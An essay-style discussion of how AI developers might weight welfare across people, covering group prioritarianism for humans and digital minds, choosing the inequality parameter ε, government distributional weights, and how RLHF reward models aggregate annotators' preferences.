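| ε | Supers' resources for each unit humans get | Humans' share if k = 1,000 | Humans' share if k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | k | 0.1% | 0.01% |
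| 0.75 | cube root of k | 9.1% | 4.4% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 1/√k | 96.9% | 99.0% |
| No upper limit | 1/k | 99.9% | 99.99% |

When ε is below 1, humans lose resources as supers become more efficient. When ε is above 1, humans gain resources, because more efficient supers need less to reach a given level of welfare. At ε = 1, efficiency doesn't affect the division, so we don't need to measure it. But someone still has to choose ε, and moving from square roots (ε = 0.5) to logarithms (ε = 1) raises humanity's share about five-hundredfold.

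With square roots, maximizing the score still replaces every human in Hong's own sequence. After 99 replacements, the one remaining human contributes 1 and the supers, with a total of 99,000, contribute about 314.6. Replacing her with ten more supers raises the score from 315.6 to 316.2. The last replacement lowers the score only if the sequence starts with at least 251 humans. With logarithms, the score peaks after 50 of the 100 replacements. Hong chose 100 only for simplicity, and he says that g must be concave enough for his argument to work. The calculation shows that the square root doesn't meet this condition when the sequence starts with 100 humans.

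### Which groups count?

Group prioritarianism becomes the ordinary priority view if each being is its own group, and the sum view, or whatever other rule we use to measure a group's welfare, if all beings belong to a single group. Humans lose out to supers in both cases, so any protection the theory gives humans depends on how we divide beings into groups.

Hong doesn't offer a full account of what counts as a separate group, but he suggests looking for features that help explain large differences in welfare. Race and gender can qualify, but the number of hairs a person has or a surname that begins with K does not. The difference between humans and supers easily qualifies. He adds that this isn't the only test, since a language minority may count as a separate group even if its members are doing as well as everyone else.

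A critic could propose the group of people with exactly the same welfare as Bob. Membership trivially explains why they differ from everyone else, and if no two people have the same welfare, everyone again has a separate group. Hong replies that we can't work out which groups matter before making any judgements about distribution. In his view, moving welfare to the people at Bob's level obviously wouldn't be better just because they belong to that group. He compares this with David Lewis's theory of "what if" statements, which relies on how similar possible worlds are to ours. Lewis used our judgements about such statements to decide what counts as similar.

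That is a reasonable way to build a theory, but it limits how useful the theory is to an AI developer. If we need to know which distributions are fair before we can identify the groups, we can't use the groups to settle a dispute about fairness. The number of groups also matters a great deal, because with logarithms every group gets the same share of resources. If supers come in ten kinds that count separately, humanity's share falls from 50% to 9.1%. If we also count humans as 200 nations, it rises to 95.2%. Shulman and Bostrom expect some digital minds to differ more from each other than a human mind differs from a cat's, so it would be hard to argue that supers are all one group.

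Group prioritarianism also makes ancient history relevant. In Hong's example, we can give a chocolate bar to Asim, who is Egyptian, or Brandon, who isn't, and the two are equally well off. If a golden age in ancient Egypt raised the Egyptians' total welfare above everyone else's, the theory implies that Brandon should get the chocolate. Hong considers this a less serious problem than Parfit's objection to averages, because the theory doesn't imply that it would be bad for either group to continue. He also regards attention to the past as an advantage, since reparations are meant to make up for past injustice. That defence works for a group that other people oppressed, but it doesn't give a good reason why Brandon should benefit because ancient Egypt prospered.

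### Splitting a group by oppression

Suppose the score is the sum of the square roots of each group's total welfare. A population with a total welfare of 1,000 that counts as one group scores √1,000, or about 31.6. If the population starts to oppress its bald members, they become a separate group. If their total welfare falls from 500 to slightly below 500 and the others stay at 500, the score rises to nearly 44.7. The bald group's welfare could fall to about 86 before the score dropped below its original level.

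Hong calls this result ridiculous. To avoid it, he adopts the *Strong Group-Affecting Principle*, under which two populations are incomparable if they contain different groups. Forming a new group through oppression then can't make the world better, but it can't make the world worse either, which he admits is an unsavoury consequence.

Hong considers a weaker principle, which treats effects on groups as one important consideration among others, such as total welfare. Under this principle, oppressing bald people can be wrong because it lowers total welfare. But replacing humanity might also be acceptable, because it would raise total welfare so much. Hong chooses the strong principle for the sake of humanity.

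He then considers three possible futures. In the first there are only humans, in the second humans and supers live together, and in the third supers replace humans entirely. The human group exists at some point in all three, but the first contains no supers, so it cannot be compared with the other two. The second and third contain the same groups, so we can compare them, and the third is worse if g is concave enough.

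So on this theory nobody has a reason to create supers, but the value of the outcome gives nobody a reason not to create them either. If a company created a few, that would count as neither an improvement nor a loss. Once they exist, transferring resources to them is an improvement until humans are down to 0.1%, if we use square roots, and only transfers beyond that point make things worse. Nicholas Agar, whom Shulman and Bostrom discuss, offers a simpler argument against creating such beings, which is that they would have a dominant claim to resources that humans need.

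Someone might also revive the replacement argument by supposing that every new super belongs to a new group. Under the strong principle, each replacement would then be neither better nor worse. Hong answers that we couldn't do this, because we would have to give each super completely different social treatment. This may be true of humans, who resemble each other and share institutions, but it is less obviously true of digital minds whose designers could give each one a different psychology.

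### Neglecting the masses

The objection that most worries Hong involves two groups. The Few are a handful of extremely well-off royals, and the Masses are a huge number of people whose lives are barely worth living. We can either double the welfare of everyone in the Masses or create one more member of the Few, whose life would be just okay. Because there are so many people in the Masses, their total welfare may be higher than the Few's, which makes them the better-off group. A concave enough g then implies that we should create the extra royal.

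Among curves in the ε family, this happens only when ε is above 1. Suppose there are a million people in the Masses at 1 each and ten royals at 100 each, and the new royal would be at 50. With square roots, doubling the welfare of the Masses raises the score by 414, and adding the royal raises it by 0.78. With logarithms, the increases are 0.69 and 0.05. At ε = 2, adding the royal raises the score about 95 times as much as doubling the welfare of the Masses. So the case as Hong describes it isn't a problem for either of the two curves he uses. But the problem returns if the benefit to the Masses is small enough. If we could give them only 1,000 units in total, the square-root score would rise by 0.50, less than the 0.78 from adding the royal.

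One of his replies is to measure group welfare differently. Hurka proposed a *variable value* view in the early 1980s, on which adding people with good lives matters a lot when the population is small, but the average matters more when it is large. If we apply this view within each group, the Masses no longer count as well off just because there are many of them. Humans aren't protected from supers if we apply it to everyone together, because once there were enough happy supers, any extra human would lower the average, even if supporting her took no resources. So this reply also relies on treating humans and supers as separate groups. Like every view that avoids the repugnant conclusion, Hurka's also has unattractive implications elsewhere.

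Hong's other reply is to accept the result. He says humans are the Few compared with insects, so a theory that always favoured the Masses might require us to give insects everything. Humans are the Masses compared with supers, so a theory that always favoured the group with the highest average would require us to give supers everything. Group prioritarianism avoids both results, and Hong thinks human survival makes some counterintuitive verdicts worth accepting. But leaving humans with a share counts in a theory's favour only if we already have reason to think they should get one. If someone doubts that humans should get a share, Hong has given them no impartial reason to send the resource to the royals.

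### Copied minds

Easy copying of digital minds can leave humans with a tiny share of resources even if none of those minds is a super-beneficiary. In a population of eight billion humans and eight trillion digital minds that turn resources into welfare exactly as well as humans do, an AI system that maximises Nash welfare across individuals would give everyone the same amount. Humans would together get about 0.1% of the total, and anyone able to make another eight trillion copies could halve that share.

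Shulman and Bostrom describe how growth in the number of digital minds would affect a universal basic income. If every mind receives the same payment, the payment could fall below what a human needs to survive. If the government instead spends the money wherever it buys the most life, it might fund a year for a digital mind rather than a day for a human. Digital minds would also outvote humans and could then change the rules on property and payments.

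*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* replies that equal treatment doesn't require equal payments. Many countries pay disability benefits to people with greater needs, and few people call this unfair to everyone else. A government could pay humans more for the same reason. The reply is right about the size of the payments, but the total cost would still depend on how many minds have a claim, and the money would run out sooner if each human received more.

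Limiting copying addresses the cause more directly. Shulman and Bostrom ask what we would do if people could pour garden waste into a machine and get a baby every few minutes. We would probably restrict its use, for example by making parents put up enough money to support each child or issuing a limited number of permits. If people could duplicate themselves before an election, we might make them share one vote with their duplicates. Applying such rules to digital minds needn't be discriminatory if we would accept them for ourselves. But it isn't clear whether an exact copy is a new individual or the same one running twice, which affects how many payments and votes there should be.

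Group prioritarianism removes the incentive to make copies in order to claim a larger share. With logarithms, humans keep half of all resources and digital minds share the other half, whether there are a thousand digital minds or a trillion. However, an individual's share would then depend on how many others were in the same group. The makers of digital minds could also gain by designing ones different enough to count as a new group.

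In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) argue that if we create AI systems that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both endangering humanity and mistreating those systems. Shulman and Bostrom consider a proposal that illustrates this difficulty, in which developers could design digital minds that want humans to keep their property and privileges. Those minds would endorse an arrangement that left them with less, and an AI system that measured welfare by satisfied preferences would record no loss. But many people would object if parents similarly edited their children's genes to make them content with a smaller share.

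## How strong the weighting should be, and who decides

Among the plans for Ana, Ben and Chloe, a very low ε favours A, a moderate one B and a high one C. So a developer who accepts the priority view still has to choose ε, and few people have any feel for what a value of 0.5 or 2 means. A 1975 thought experiment by the economist Arthur Okun makes the number easier to grasp. Someone carries money from the rich to the poor in a leaky bucket, so only part of it arrives. The leaks represent losses such as administrative costs and weaker incentives to work. Okun asked how much leakage people would accept before they would rather stop the transfer.

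### How much may leak?

We can ask the same question about welfare. Suppose one person has four times as much welfare as another. A small gain to the worse-off person then counts 4^ε times as much as the same gain to the better-off one, so a transfer is worthwhile if more than 1/4^ε of it arrives:

largest acceptable loss = 1 − 1/4^ε

| ε | Weight on the worse-off person's gain | Largest acceptable loss |
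|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | none |
| 0.1 | 1.15 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50% |
| 1 | 4 | 75% |
| 2 | 16 | 94% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 99.9% |

With no upper limit on ε, which gives maximin, any loss short of 100% is acceptable.

The formula can also be used to find ε from the largest loss a person would accept. Someone who would accept a loss of up to a fifth has an ε of about 0.16. She can check this against another pair of people. If one has a hundred times the welfare of the other, the same ε allows a loss of about 52%. If that seems far too low to her, no single ε describes her views, and she has to revise one of her answers or use a different curve.

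These figures apply only to small transfers, because a larger transfer narrows the gap as it proceeds. Suppose two people have 16 and 4 units, and we add up the square roots (ε = 0.5). The acceptable loss starts at half of what is transferred and falls to zero by the time the two are level. If we take seven units from the better-off person, leaving 9, the other has to gain at least five to make up for it, which also brings them to 9. The acceptable loss on the whole transfer is therefore two units in seven, or 29%.

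### Income weights in government appraisal

Governments face Okun's question about money whenever they compare projects. A standard cost-benefit analysis adds up what each person would be willing to pay for a change. Manski (2025), in *What is the General Welfare?*, discusses a city deciding where to send its police. Richer people can pay more for the same safety, so the analysis can favour moving officers from a poor neighbourhood to a wealthy one. Economists often defend such results by arguing that the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, but the analysis doesn't require them to do so.

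Distributional weights correct for this by counting a pound for more when a poorer person gets it. The size of the weight depends on how quickly extra money loses value as a person gets richer, which economists call the elasticity of the marginal utility of consumption. At an elasticity of 1, a pound is worth four times as much to someone with a quarter of the income. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* uses 1.0 and cites estimates of 1.3 and 1.5, which would raise the weight from 4 to about 6 or 8. HM Treasury uses the 1.0 figure to compare people today with people in the future, who will probably be richer. The same reasoning applies to rich and poor people alive now, although a government may choose a different figure for them.

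The Green Book is the British government's guide to judging spending proposals. HM Treasury published the current edition, *The Green Book (2026)*, in February 2026 and has withdrawn the earlier ones. According to Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger*, officials now have stronger guidance to consider who gains and loses, and to use distributional weights where relevant. The discount rate was still under review then. HM Treasury has since published the *Green Book Discount Rate Review 2026* with its own response, so the 1.0 may change.

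Using the weights requires knowing who ends up with the benefit. In May 2026 the Department for Transport published *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal*, which examines how to apply the weights and considers benefits that pass from one market into another. For example, if a faster bus route raises rents, the benefit may go to landlords instead of the tenants who ride the bus.

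The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issues Circular A-4, which guides agencies on how to analyse regulations. The November 2023 version let agencies use weights based on the marginal utility of income (*Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation*, 2025). That version applied to proposed rules from March 2024. OMB rescinded it in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version (*Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*).

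None of these figures tells a developer what ε should be for welfare. Suppose two people have incomes of €20,000 and €80,000, and each doubling of income adds one unit of welfare. A utilitarian will count a euro four times as much for the poorer person, and so accept a leak of up to 75%. If the two are at welfare levels of 2 and 4, someone who also applies an ε of 1 to welfare will double that weight to 8 and accept a leak of up to 87.5%. (At levels of 6 and 8, the weight would be only 5.3, since the priority view depends on where zero is.)

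A developer who applied the Treasury's value of 1.0 to scores that already measure welfare would adjust for the diminishing returns of money a second time.

### Asking people

Another way to arrive at a weighting is to see what people choose. Weidinger and colleagues did this in 2023 with an AI assistant that could help the members of a group. Some participants knew how well placed they would be in the group when they picked the assistant's principle, and others didn't. Those who didn't know were more likely to tell it to help the worst off.

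This is weaker support for Rawls than it looks. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, points out that ignorance of who you will be doesn't by itself justify priority for the worst off, since Harsanyi's observer was equally ignorant and chose the sum. Neuman also notes that a wealthy person behind a veil of ignorance still has a lifetime's experience of being wealthy. An experiment can hide her place in a game, but it can't remove the influence of that experience on her views. A choice between two principles also shows only which one people prefer, and doesn't give a value of ε.

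Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, compared the sum with Nash's product directly. They asked adults in the United States to imagine that a health department wanted feedback on three proposals, each affecting three groups of equal size. The proposals would shorten waits or journeys, lengthen lives, or make medical visits cheaper, and participants had to choose the "best compromise". In the scenario that the paper illustrates, the savings per visit are:

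| | First group | Second group | Third group | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal one | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Proposal two | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Proposal three | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

Proposal two has the highest sum, and proposal three the highest product. The researchers generated 19,657 such scenarios from the numbers 1, 51 and 101, and the two rules disagreed in only 162 of them. They tested 18 of these, with 216 responses in each of four conditions. Participants saw the numbers alone, or with an area chart, a three-dimensional chart, or both. The proposal with the highest sum takes up the most space in the area chart, and the one with the highest product takes up the most space in the three-dimensional chart.

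| | Chose the highest product | Chose the highest sum |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 54% | 17% |
| Area chart | 76% | 12% |
| Three-dimensional chart | 67% | 18% |
| Both charts | 73% | 11% |

The charts can't explain the preference for the product, because that preference was strongest among people who saw the chart that favours the sum. But the numbers alone seem to have confused people. When both rules favoured the same proposal, only 42% of the participants without charts chose it, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

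Moore and colleagues found that people also preferred the product to maximin, and to a sum minus a penalty for gaps between groups. They cite earlier experiments in which people preferred the sum to maximin. These results suggest that most people want to give extra, but not unlimited, weight to those who get least.

The participants' answers don't narrow down the strength of the weighting much further. In the illustrated scenario, proposal three comes first at any ε above about 0.47, not only on Nash's rule. Participants also saw dollars, days and years rather than amounts of welfare. If they thought that the second fifty dollars matter less than the first, they could have picked proposal three to maximise total welfare. Nobody told them how well off the groups were to begin with, so their answers are about sharing gains, as in Nash's theory of bargaining, and are little evidence about priority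 for people whose lives are going badly. The words "best compromise" may also have made an even split more attractive.

If most of an AI system's users would choose a rule like Nash's product, its developer has evidence that they would accept it, and perhaps that they would resent a plain sum, but not that the rule is right. As Neuman says, a discriminatory policy could have strong public support without being just.

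### Putting ε to a vote

If experiments can't show which weighting is right, someone has to choose one while people disagree. Ana has a reason to argue for a high ε and Chloe for a low one, and the developer may have interests of her own.

One approach in the philosophy of AI alignment is to look not for the true moral theory but for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection. These might be principles that many moral traditions already share, that people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, or that people select by vote.

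People who disagree about how strong the weighting should be can sometimes still agree on which plan is best. Suppose one person has four times the welfare of another. Someone with an ε of 0.2 would accept losing up to 24% of a transfer from the better-off person to the worse-off one, and someone with an ε of 3 would accept losing up to 98%, yet both rank plan B first. A veil of ignorance is less helpful for settling the disagreement, since Harsanyi and Rawls both used one and reached very different conclusions.

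In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues argue that developers should draw on social choice theory, the study of how to combine people's preferences or judgements into a group decision. They expect this to be fairer, to catch considerations that a narrow group would miss, and to win wider acceptance. But the theory offers many voting methods, and in their example with 23 voters and three options, three well-known methods each produce a different winner.

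The same thing can happen with ε. Suppose nine people have to choose between plans A, B, C and D. Four of them have an ε of 0, two have an ε of 1 and three have an ε of 5.

- If each person votes for a favourite, A wins with four votes, against three for C and two for B.
- If B's supporters then switch to their next choice because B came third, C beats A by five votes to four.
- If the group votes on the plans two at a time, B beats each of the others.

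They could vote on ε itself instead. The average of their values is about 1.9, which selects B. But if one of the three people with an ε of 5 claimed 50, the average would rise to 6.9 and C would win. The median would stay at 1, so it seems a better choice if people may exaggerate, although it also ignores how strongly anyone feels.

Another question is who gets a vote. Conitzer and colleagues start with everyone the system will affect. If that is too many people to ask, they suggest selecting a representative sample, as citizens' assemblies do, or letting people elect representatives or pass their vote to someone they trust. Small children and animals would need others to speak for them. So far, developers have mostly used platforms such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork to recruit the people who give feedback. Such a group is easy to assemble, but it is hard to justify letting its members vote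 on behalf of everyone else.

Voters also need a question they can answer. Conitzer and colleagues want feedback that is natural to give, informative and usable in training. Most people could say how much of a benefit may be lost in transferring it from a better-off person to a worse-off one, though hardly anyone can state a value for ε.

### Counting people's views about distribution

Manski, in a revised version of his paper from October 2025, proposes putting people's opinions about distribution into the social welfare function itself. Economists usually assume that people care only about their own situation. Manski gives each person's utility a second part:

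utility = value of what the person chooses for herself + value she places on how opportunities are distributed

Social welfare is the average utility, so the strength of the concern for equality comes from the population instead of the analyst.

In one of his cases, a planner can offer an extra option to only part of a population and picks the recipients at random. Say that the option is an AI tutor, that an offer brings a pupil one unit of welfare on average, and that pupils dislike unequal access. If φ is the share who get the offer, the average change in utility might be

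φ − 4φ(1 − φ)

If the tutor can serve half of the pupils, offering it to all of that half gives 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so it is better for nobody to have it. If it can serve 90%, offering it to all of them gives 0.9 − 0.36 = 0.54, so they should all get the offer. The best policy switches from offering it to nobody to offering it to everyone the tutor can serve when capacity passes 75%. Below that point the planner levels down because she adds up what people want, without adding any equality term of her own.

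The result depends on what kind of equality people care about. In Manski's other case, people care only about differences between two groups. A policy can fully satisfy that concern by giving each group the same share of offers, no matter how unequal access is within each group.

A developer could learn almost nothing about these preferences, and therefore about ε, from people's behaviour, such as clicks and purchases. Manski proves that in a large population, under fairly general conditions, rational people choose as if they cared only about themselves. A pupil who strongly favours equal access will still accept the tutor, because refusing it would make no noticeable difference to anyone else's access. Manski recommends instead asking people what they would choose in hypothetical situations.

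Fleurbaey, whom Manski quotes, would leave such preferences out because what people receive shouldn't depend on how much goodwill or malice others feel towards them. Manski acknowledges that some people want more inequality or favour discrimination. If Ben's neighbours disliked him, counting their feelings would reduce his share. The economists Ernst Fehr and Gary Charness reply that economics is supposed to respect people's preferences, and that many people care about equality. Both sides have a point, but a developer who counts the kind preferences and drops the cruel ones is again deciding for everyone which views matter.

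Manski's earlier version also suggests that people may have preferences about the rule for combining preferences. But combining those preferences also requires a rule, so someone still has to choose one.

### Counting equality twice

A developer that includes people's dislike of inequality in its measure of welfare and then applies an ε above zero may penalise the same gap twice. Suppose an AI system can leave Ana at 1 and Chloe at 9, or bring both to 3.8.

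| | Ana at 1, Chloe at 9 | Both at 3.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of welfare | 10 | 7.6 |
| Sum, if each loses 0.1 for every unit of the gap | 8.4 | 7.6 |
| Sum of square roots | 4 | 3.90 |
| Square roots, after each loses 0.1 for every unit of the gap | 3.31 | 3.90 |

The unequal outcome scores higher if we only count the two women's dislike of the gap or only take square roots. If we do both, the equal outcome scores higher.

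Whether this is a mistake depends on what the deduction of 0.1 stands for. If the gap makes Ana ashamed and Chloe uneasy, their lives go worse, and a holder of the priority view should count that loss before applying any weights. But if they just believe that inequality is wrong, their belief is an opinion about which outcome is better, and the developer already answered that question by choosing the square root.

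*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes *welfare preferences* from *all-things-considered preferences*. Welfare preferences concern only how well a person's own life goes, and Harsanyi's theorem applies most naturally to these. All-things-considered preferences also include the person's moral and social views. The preferences that a developer collects may be of either kind, or neither. In the paper's example, most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that can reproduce copyrighted stories. The sum of their answers may fairly measure immediate enjoyment, but not whether the chatbot should reproduce them.

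Opinions can also count too often because many people share them. Suppose a million onlookers each lose a hundred-thousandth of a unit of welfare for every unit of the gap between Ana and Chloe. With a gap of eight, they lose 80 units in total, eight times the combined welfare of Ana and Chloe. If the onlookers were only expressing a moral view, its weight would grow with their number, even though the reasons for it stayed the same. The simplest protection is to ask people separately how their own lives would go and what they think is fair, and to use their answers about fairness only to choose the rule.

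### Agreeing on norms instead

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather AI systems did not maximise any weighted total of everyone's preferences. They doubt people will ever agree on a single scale for ranking all outcomes, and they fear whoever built such a system would impose their values on everyone else. They propose a *contractualist* approach, in which the people with a stake in an AI system negotiate the standards it has to follow. The standards would suit the system's role. A self-driving car, for example, should follow the rules of the road.

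Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow extra weight for particular people. Copyright holders might get a veto over a chatbot that reproduces their stories. A developer collecting judgements about harmful content might choose annotators from the groups that the content is most likely to hurt, either because their interests deserve priority or because they know more about the harm. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues judge such rules by how well they serve a purpose, and don't treat them as definitions of what is right. On this view, a hospital and a tutoring company could use different weights without either being wrong about morality.

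This seems a sensible way to divide up the problem, and people will probably find it easier to agree on how a triage system should behave than on a number for all of ethics. But a norm for triage still implies a number. If a clinic gives its only bed to the sickest patient, it has adopted something like maximin for that decision. If it instead gives the bed to whoever will gain the most, it has set ε to zero. Someone who thinks the first norm gives the worst off too much priority and the second too little wants a weight in between.

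Negotiation can also distribute benefits unfairly, because people with more power can hold out for better terms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that an agreement is fair only under certain conditions, such as a fair starting position or reasons that nobody could reasonably reject. They suggest that people who fail to agree follow the norms that people would agree to, or that each party run its own system if this does little harm to others. Separate systems don't resolve the dispute when the parties want the same bed, and Ana and Chloe may disagree about which norms they would have agreed to.

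Manski more modestly suggests, for now, working out the best policy under several assumptions about what people prefer. For the four plans, a developer could announce that she has chosen B and that it is best at any ε between about 0.08 and 4. Chloe could then object that 0.08 is already too much, or Ana that 4 is too little, and each would have to say how much total welfare she would give up for a more equal distribution.

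## Distributional weights in how AI systems are trained

A developer who has chosen a value of ε still has to build it into training, and standard RLHF has no parameter for it. Annotators only pick the better of two answers, without reporting how well off either one leaves them, and the developer has to turn those picks into a single objective.

### From many comparisons to one reward model

From the annotators' choices, the developer fits a *reward model*, which gives each answer a score, r. The standard assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that an annotator picks answer a over answer b with probability

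P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. The software adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The developer then trains the chatbot on these scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

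The formula uses the same r for all annotators. If they pick a in 70% of comparisons, the best-fitting r scores a about 0.85 higher than the alternative. This gap is the same whether every annotator mildly preferred a or two groups firmly disagreed.

The penalty then affects how often people get each answer. Suppose the original model was equally likely to give *a* or *b*. With a penalty weight of 1, the trained chatbot gives *a* 70% of the time, as often as the annotators picked it. With a weight of 0.1, it gives *a* more than 99.9% of the time. Developers use the penalty to stop the chatbot drifting towards strange answers that happen to score well, but it also determines how often a minority gets the answer it prefers.

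Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that scores fitted to everyone's pooled choices rank answers in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter gives an answer one point for every alternative she ranks below it. Suppose 70% of annotators rank four answers a, b, c, d, and the other 30% rank them b, c, d, a. If they compare all the pairs equally often, a averages 2.1 points and b averages 2.3, so b comes first even though 70% prefer a to b. Without c and d, a would win by 0.7 to 0.3. A developer could therefore reverse the order of a and b by adding two poor answers to the comparisons, without anyone changing their mind.

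### What choices show about strength of preference

Repeated choices between similar answers can show how much better one answer is than another if people are sometimes inconsistent, but a single choice can't. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone who picks one answer over another 73% of the time prefers it by 1 unit, and someone who picks it 95% of the time prefers it by 3. The unit is the amount of randomness in a person's choices.

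Comparing two people this way also assumes that their choices are equally random. Ben may pick option a 95% of the time because the difference matters a lot to him, or because he reads carefully. Ana may pick option b only 73% of the time because she is tired. If her choices are three times as random as his, her preference is as strong as his, but we can't tell from their choices whether this is the case. Harsanyi needed a similar assumption to compare people's utilities from gambles.

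Pooling people's choices can give the wrong average even if everyone's choices are equally random. Suppose 70% of users gain 1 unit from a and nothing from b, while 30% gain 3 units from b and nothing from a. The average gain is 0.7 from a and 0.9 from b. The majority pick a 73% of the time and the minority pick it 5% of the time, so a wins 52.6% of all comparisons. The reward model scores a about 0.10 higher, although b is better by 0.2 on average. Even if the minority gained a million units from b, a would still win 51.2% of comparisons.

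A population in which everyone gained 0.10 more from *a* than from *b* would also pick *a* 52.6% of the time. In that population *a* is better on average, so no method can find the better answer from this percentage alone. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) cites a proof that recovering the population's average utility is impossible in general.

They also show that when the differences between answers follow a normal distribution, standard training on pooled preferences weights each person by the average of p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the person picks a given answer. In the 70/30 case, this product is 0.20 for someone in the majority and 0.045 for someone in the minority. People who are nearly certain which answer they want, perhaps because they care most about it, therefore get the least weight.

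### One disagreement under four rules

Even a developer who knows all these gains has to choose a rule for combining them. If the chatbot gives a with probability q and b otherwise, each person in the majority expects to gain q units and each person in the minority expects to gain 3(1 − q).

| Rule | How often users get a | Majority's expected gain | Minority's expected gain | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
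| Majority choice | Always | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Sum | Never | 0 | 3 | 0.90 |
| Maximin | 75% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Nash welfare, counting each user | 70% | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.76 |

Maximin sets q equal to 3(1 − q), because any other value would leave one group worse off. Population-weighted Nash welfare maximises 0.7 log q + 0.3 log 3(1 − q), which peaks at q = 0.7. The share of a is about 65% at ε = 0.5 and rises towards 75% as ε grows. A developer who is sure that ε should be at least 0.5 can therefore narrow the share of a to between about 65% and 75%.

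The last two rules weight expected gains, so they use the ex ante order. If the chatbot gave one answer, once, to everybody, one group would get nothing whichever answer it gave, and ex post weighting would give no reason to mix. Mixing makes more sense for people who ask similar questions every day, since their gains will average out. All four rules also depend only on gains, so they would give the minority no extra weight if it were much poorer to begin with.

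Maximin and Nash welfare respond differently to the strength of the minority's preference. If the minority gained 30 units from b instead of 3, maximin would choose b only about 3% of the time, because that would be enough to give the minority the same expected gain as the majority. Nash welfare would still choose b 30% of the time.

This matters if users can misreport their gains. Under the sum, the majority could get *a* every time by claiming to gain 2 units from it. Under maximin, the minority could get *b* half the time by understating its gain from *b* as 1 unit, which would double its real expected gain from 0.75 to 1.5. Under Nash welfare, neither claim would change the result, because the rule doesn't depend on the units people use.

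Wojtowicz and colleagues study rules under which nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. One such rule is to pick a participant at random and follow her preferences, which in this case also gives answer *a* 70% of the time. They prove that a single model can reproduce the expected result without drawing a participant, provided everyone's utility is a weighted sum of the same features of the answers. The rule protects minorities in proportion to their numbers, but like majority choice it does not take into account how much anyone benefits.

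### Estimating the sum more accurately

Aouad and colleagues aim for total welfare, and propose to get closer to it by fitting the reward model differently. Standard training penalises the model according to the probability it gave to each recorded choice. Their *sign estimator* counts only whether the model gave the higher score to the answer the annotator picked.

The guarantee assumes that people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. When two answers are compared, the one with the higher average utility then wins more than half the time, so with enough data the method ranks answers in the right order. Standard training can get the order wrong even under this assumption, because one set of scores has to match the win rates for all pairs at once.

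Preferences in the 70/30 case are asymmetric. The average preference for a over b is −0.2, with the majority 1.2 above it and the minority 2.8 below. Since a wins 52.6% of comparisons, the sign estimator picks a, as standard training does. The two methods always agree when there are only two answers.

The test used 200 simulated people. For each, the researchers gave the language model GPT-4o-mini a summary of a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions and asked how likely that person was to prefer one answer to another, for 43,834 pairs. They measured error as the angle between the estimated direction of the average preference and the true one, so 0° is perfect and 90° means the two are unrelated. The sign estimator reduced the angle from 63° to 41° and the share of pairs on which the model disagreed with the true average from about 12% to 8%.

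The simulated preferences weren't symmetric, so the method can help even when its main assumption fails. But 41° is a large error, and real annotators may disagree in ways that GPT-4o-mini's imitations of them don't. The method also recovers only the order of the average utilities. A developer who sets ε above zero needs to know how much each person gains, which a better estimate of the average doesn't provide.

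### Protecting the worst-off group

Recording which annotator made each choice preserves some of the information that pooling loses. In 2024, Chakraborty and colleagues proposed MaxMin-RLHF, which trains a model for the least satisfied group of annotators. According to Aouad and colleagues, the software finds the groups by assigning each annotator to the group whose reward model best explains her choices, refitting each group's reward model, and repeating. Also in 2024, Zhong and colleagues worked on training with social welfare functions more generally.

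Using more groups doesn't necessarily give a better picture of the population. When Aouad and colleagues used this grouping method to estimate average utility, two groups worked better than standard training, but the results got worse with three or five. They suggest that each group may have had too little data, or that the software produced a poor division.

Maximin also gives tiny groups a lot of power. Suppose 1% of users gain a tenth of a unit from a third answer, c, and nothing from a or b, while everyone else gains nothing from c. Maximin would give c about 88% of the time, because the 1% need it that often to gain as much as the others. Each user's expected gain would then be only 0.09 units. Population-weighted Nash welfare would give c 1% of the time. As with Hong's groups of humans and digital minds, the result depends on which groups the developer recognises.

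### Answers in proportion to their supporters

Kim and colleagues propose a method that doesn't require knowing which annotator made which choice. For each answer, it finds the comparison in which the answer does worst and records the share of annotators who prefer it there. The share of annotators who like that answer best can't be larger than this, since they would pick it in every comparison. The chatbot then gives each answer with probability proportional to its recorded share.

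If the annotators choose consistently, this gives *a* 70% of the time and *b* 30%. Adding *c* and *d* from the Borda example does not change these shares, because each loses at least one comparison unanimously and so gets a share of zero.

The method guarantees that each group gets its favourite answer at least some fraction of its proportional share of the time, meaning the share that matches the group's size. When only two answers remain after removing any that everyone ranks below another answer, each group gets exactly its proportional share. With more answers, the results can be much less proportional, because pairwise comparisons don't reveal how many people like each answer best. Kim and colleagues prove that with M answers, no method based on such comparisons can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its proportional share, or a tenth when there are 20 answers.

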